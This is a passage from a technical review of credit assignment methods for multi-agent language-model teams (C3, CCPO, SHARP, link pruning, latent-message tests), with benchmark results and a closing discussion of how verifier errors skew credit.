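The true differences between opening messages had a variance of only 0.003 in the longest chain, compared with 0.077 in the chain of two. Under the paper's formula, the longest chain would need roughly 100 continuations per message in each half, instead of two, to match the reliability of the shortest. Li's chain model predicts that early steps look unimportant while later ones are unreliable, but the first agent here was only a reader, and its message may in fact have mattered little.

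Where messages did matter, running the team onward from a message estimated its credit much better than using a critic to predict the result. In the two-agent team, C3's estimates from four continuations had a rank correlation of 0.69 with a reference based on 16 new ones. A critic trained on the same rollouts reached 0.29, and it still scored lower than C3 with four times as many rollouts. Two separate references had a correlation of only 0.73 with each other, so C3 was close to the highest score measurable with this test.

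C3 also trained a better two-agent team. With answers limited to 512 tokens, its team scored 82.8% on MATH-500, compared with 74.5% for shared reward and 69.3% for a critic, averaged over five runs each. On the easier GSM8K, C3 and shared reward both scored 93.4%. With a limit of 2,048 tokens and one run per method, C3 improved the starting model by an average of 2.3 points over four benchmarks, compared with 1.2 for the critic, so the large lead on MATH-500 may depend partly on the short limit. With the longer limit, training with shared reward broke down late, and responses grew until they hit the limit.

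### Removing an agent

Removing an agent is simpler than writing alternatives to its message. Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration*, train a thinker, which writes down its reasoning, and a solver, which reads it and answers. Their method, CCPO, credits the thinker with the team's reward minus the reward when the solver works alone. Removing the solver would leave no answer, so its credit is a mixture of the two rewards.

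Chen, Sun and colleagues object that removal measures the value of having a message at all. Suppose the solver succeeds 50% of the time alone and 60% of the time with an average message. A below-average message that leads to 55% success gets a credit of +0.05 under removal, but −0.05 when compared with the average message. This difference of 0.10 is the same for every message at that point, so the messages keep their order, but credits for different agents are no longer comparable. The difference needn't bias training, because the solver's success rate alone doesn't depend on the thinker's message and is therefore a valid baseline in Ben-Gal and Tong's sense.

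With GRPO, CCPO improved accuracy on MATH-500 by 1.0 to 2.2 percentage points over shared reward for all four models that Li, Tian and colleagues tried. Other results were mixed. On AMC 2023, for example, a 1.5-billion-parameter model rose from 20% to 35%, while a 7-billion-parameter model fell from 57.5% to 45%. Each figure comes from a single run, and CCPO used extra computing time. The thinker also had limited value, since removing it from three of the trained teams lowered accuracy on MATH-500 by only 1.4 to 4.6 points.

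The Shapley value, from game theory, averages what an agent adds over all the orders in which the team could assemble. In the example where the solver succeeds 50% of the time alone and 60% with the thinker, suppose the thinker can't answer alone. The thinker adds nothing if it comes first and 0.10 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0.05. The solver's is 0.55, and the two add up to the team's 0.60. Scoring each agent by how much the team loses without it would give 0.10 and 0.60, which add up to 0.70.

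Calculating the Shapley value exactly requires the value of every possible group of agents, and the number of groups doubles with each additional agent. SHARP, the method in *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026), is named after the Shapley value but masks one worker at a time and measures how the result changes, much as CCPO does. A planner that assigns the work gets a share of its workers' average credit, with negative credits counted as zero.

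On four search and question-answering benchmarks, SHARP averaged 32.6%, compared with 30.8% for MATPO, an earlier method that uses a shared reward. The percentage of harmful workers fell from 5.48% to 4.40%. SHARP also rewards valid tool calls, so this comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from crediting workers separately.

### Which links matter

The same kind of test can show which agents need to communicate. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Efficient and Explainable Communication Topologies for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, block one communication link at a time, run the team again, and record the change in its score. Many links don't affect the final score, so the researchers also check whether the answers vary more from run to run when a link is blocked. They then train a small model to predict which links a team doesn't need.

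They applied this model to teams designed by four existing methods and tested each on six benchmarks. Token use fell in all 24 combinations, by 20% to 26% overall for each design method. Accuracy rose in 16 combinations, fell in seven and stayed the same in one, and the averages rose by 0.4 to 1.1 percentage points. Random pruning usually lowered accuracy, so the measurements identified links that mattered.

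Testing links one at a time can miss links that back each other up. If two agents pass on the same essential fact, blocking either link alone changes nothing, so both look useless, although the team needs one of them. The agents also stayed fixed, so the study explains existing teams but doesn't test whether link scores would help train them.

Another approach takes less compute because it measures how strongly an agent's output depends on each message without running the team again. In *Behavioral Probes for Information Flow in LLM Swarms* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a critic agent relied more on experts whose field matched the question. In a test with tools, removing the evidence that agents relied on least left the number of correct answers at 11 of 52, while removing the evidence they relied on most reduced it to eight. This test is a weak check on whether reliance predicts importance,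 because only six pieces of evidence were decisive.

### Whether the content of a message matters

Removing a message can change the result even if the receiver doesn't use the message's content. Zhang and Emu (2026), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, examined latent messages, which are internal numerical states that one model passes to another instead of text. They compared the receiver's accuracy with the real message, with no message, and with a message the sender had produced for a different problem.

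| Model and benchmark | Total effect of the message | Effect of a message about another problem | Extra effect of the right content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | −1.0 | −6.2 | +5.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | +1.7 | +4.0 | −2.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH-500 | +15.0 | +8.3 | +6.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, MATH-500 | +10.0 | +8.1 | +1.9 |

The effects are in percentage points. In the first row, the message seems to do almost nothing because its content helped but its mere presence hurt. In the third row, more than half of the benefit remained when the message was about the wrong problem, yet measuring credit by removing the message would give the sender the full 15 points. The tests used only 40 to 100 problems each, and the content effects for the 8-billion-parameter model could be due to chance.

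Zhang and Emu also had the receiver write its own message, using the same amount of compute. On GSM8K, the smaller model did about as well with its own message as with the sender's, so the content was useful but a second agent may not have been necessary. On MATH-500, the larger model scored 10 points higher with the sender's message than with its own.

### Verifier errors in comparisons between runs

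Testing a message by replacing or removing it means comparing verdicts on runs with and without the change. As in comparisons between single steps, random verifier errors shrink the difference and raise the number of runs needed to detect it.

Systematic reward errors can assign credit to the wrong agent as well as to the wrong step. Suppose a judge accepts any answer with a confident opening, and the thinker's message leads the solver to write such an opening. Removing the message also removes the opening, so the thinker gets positive credit even if its reasoning was useless.
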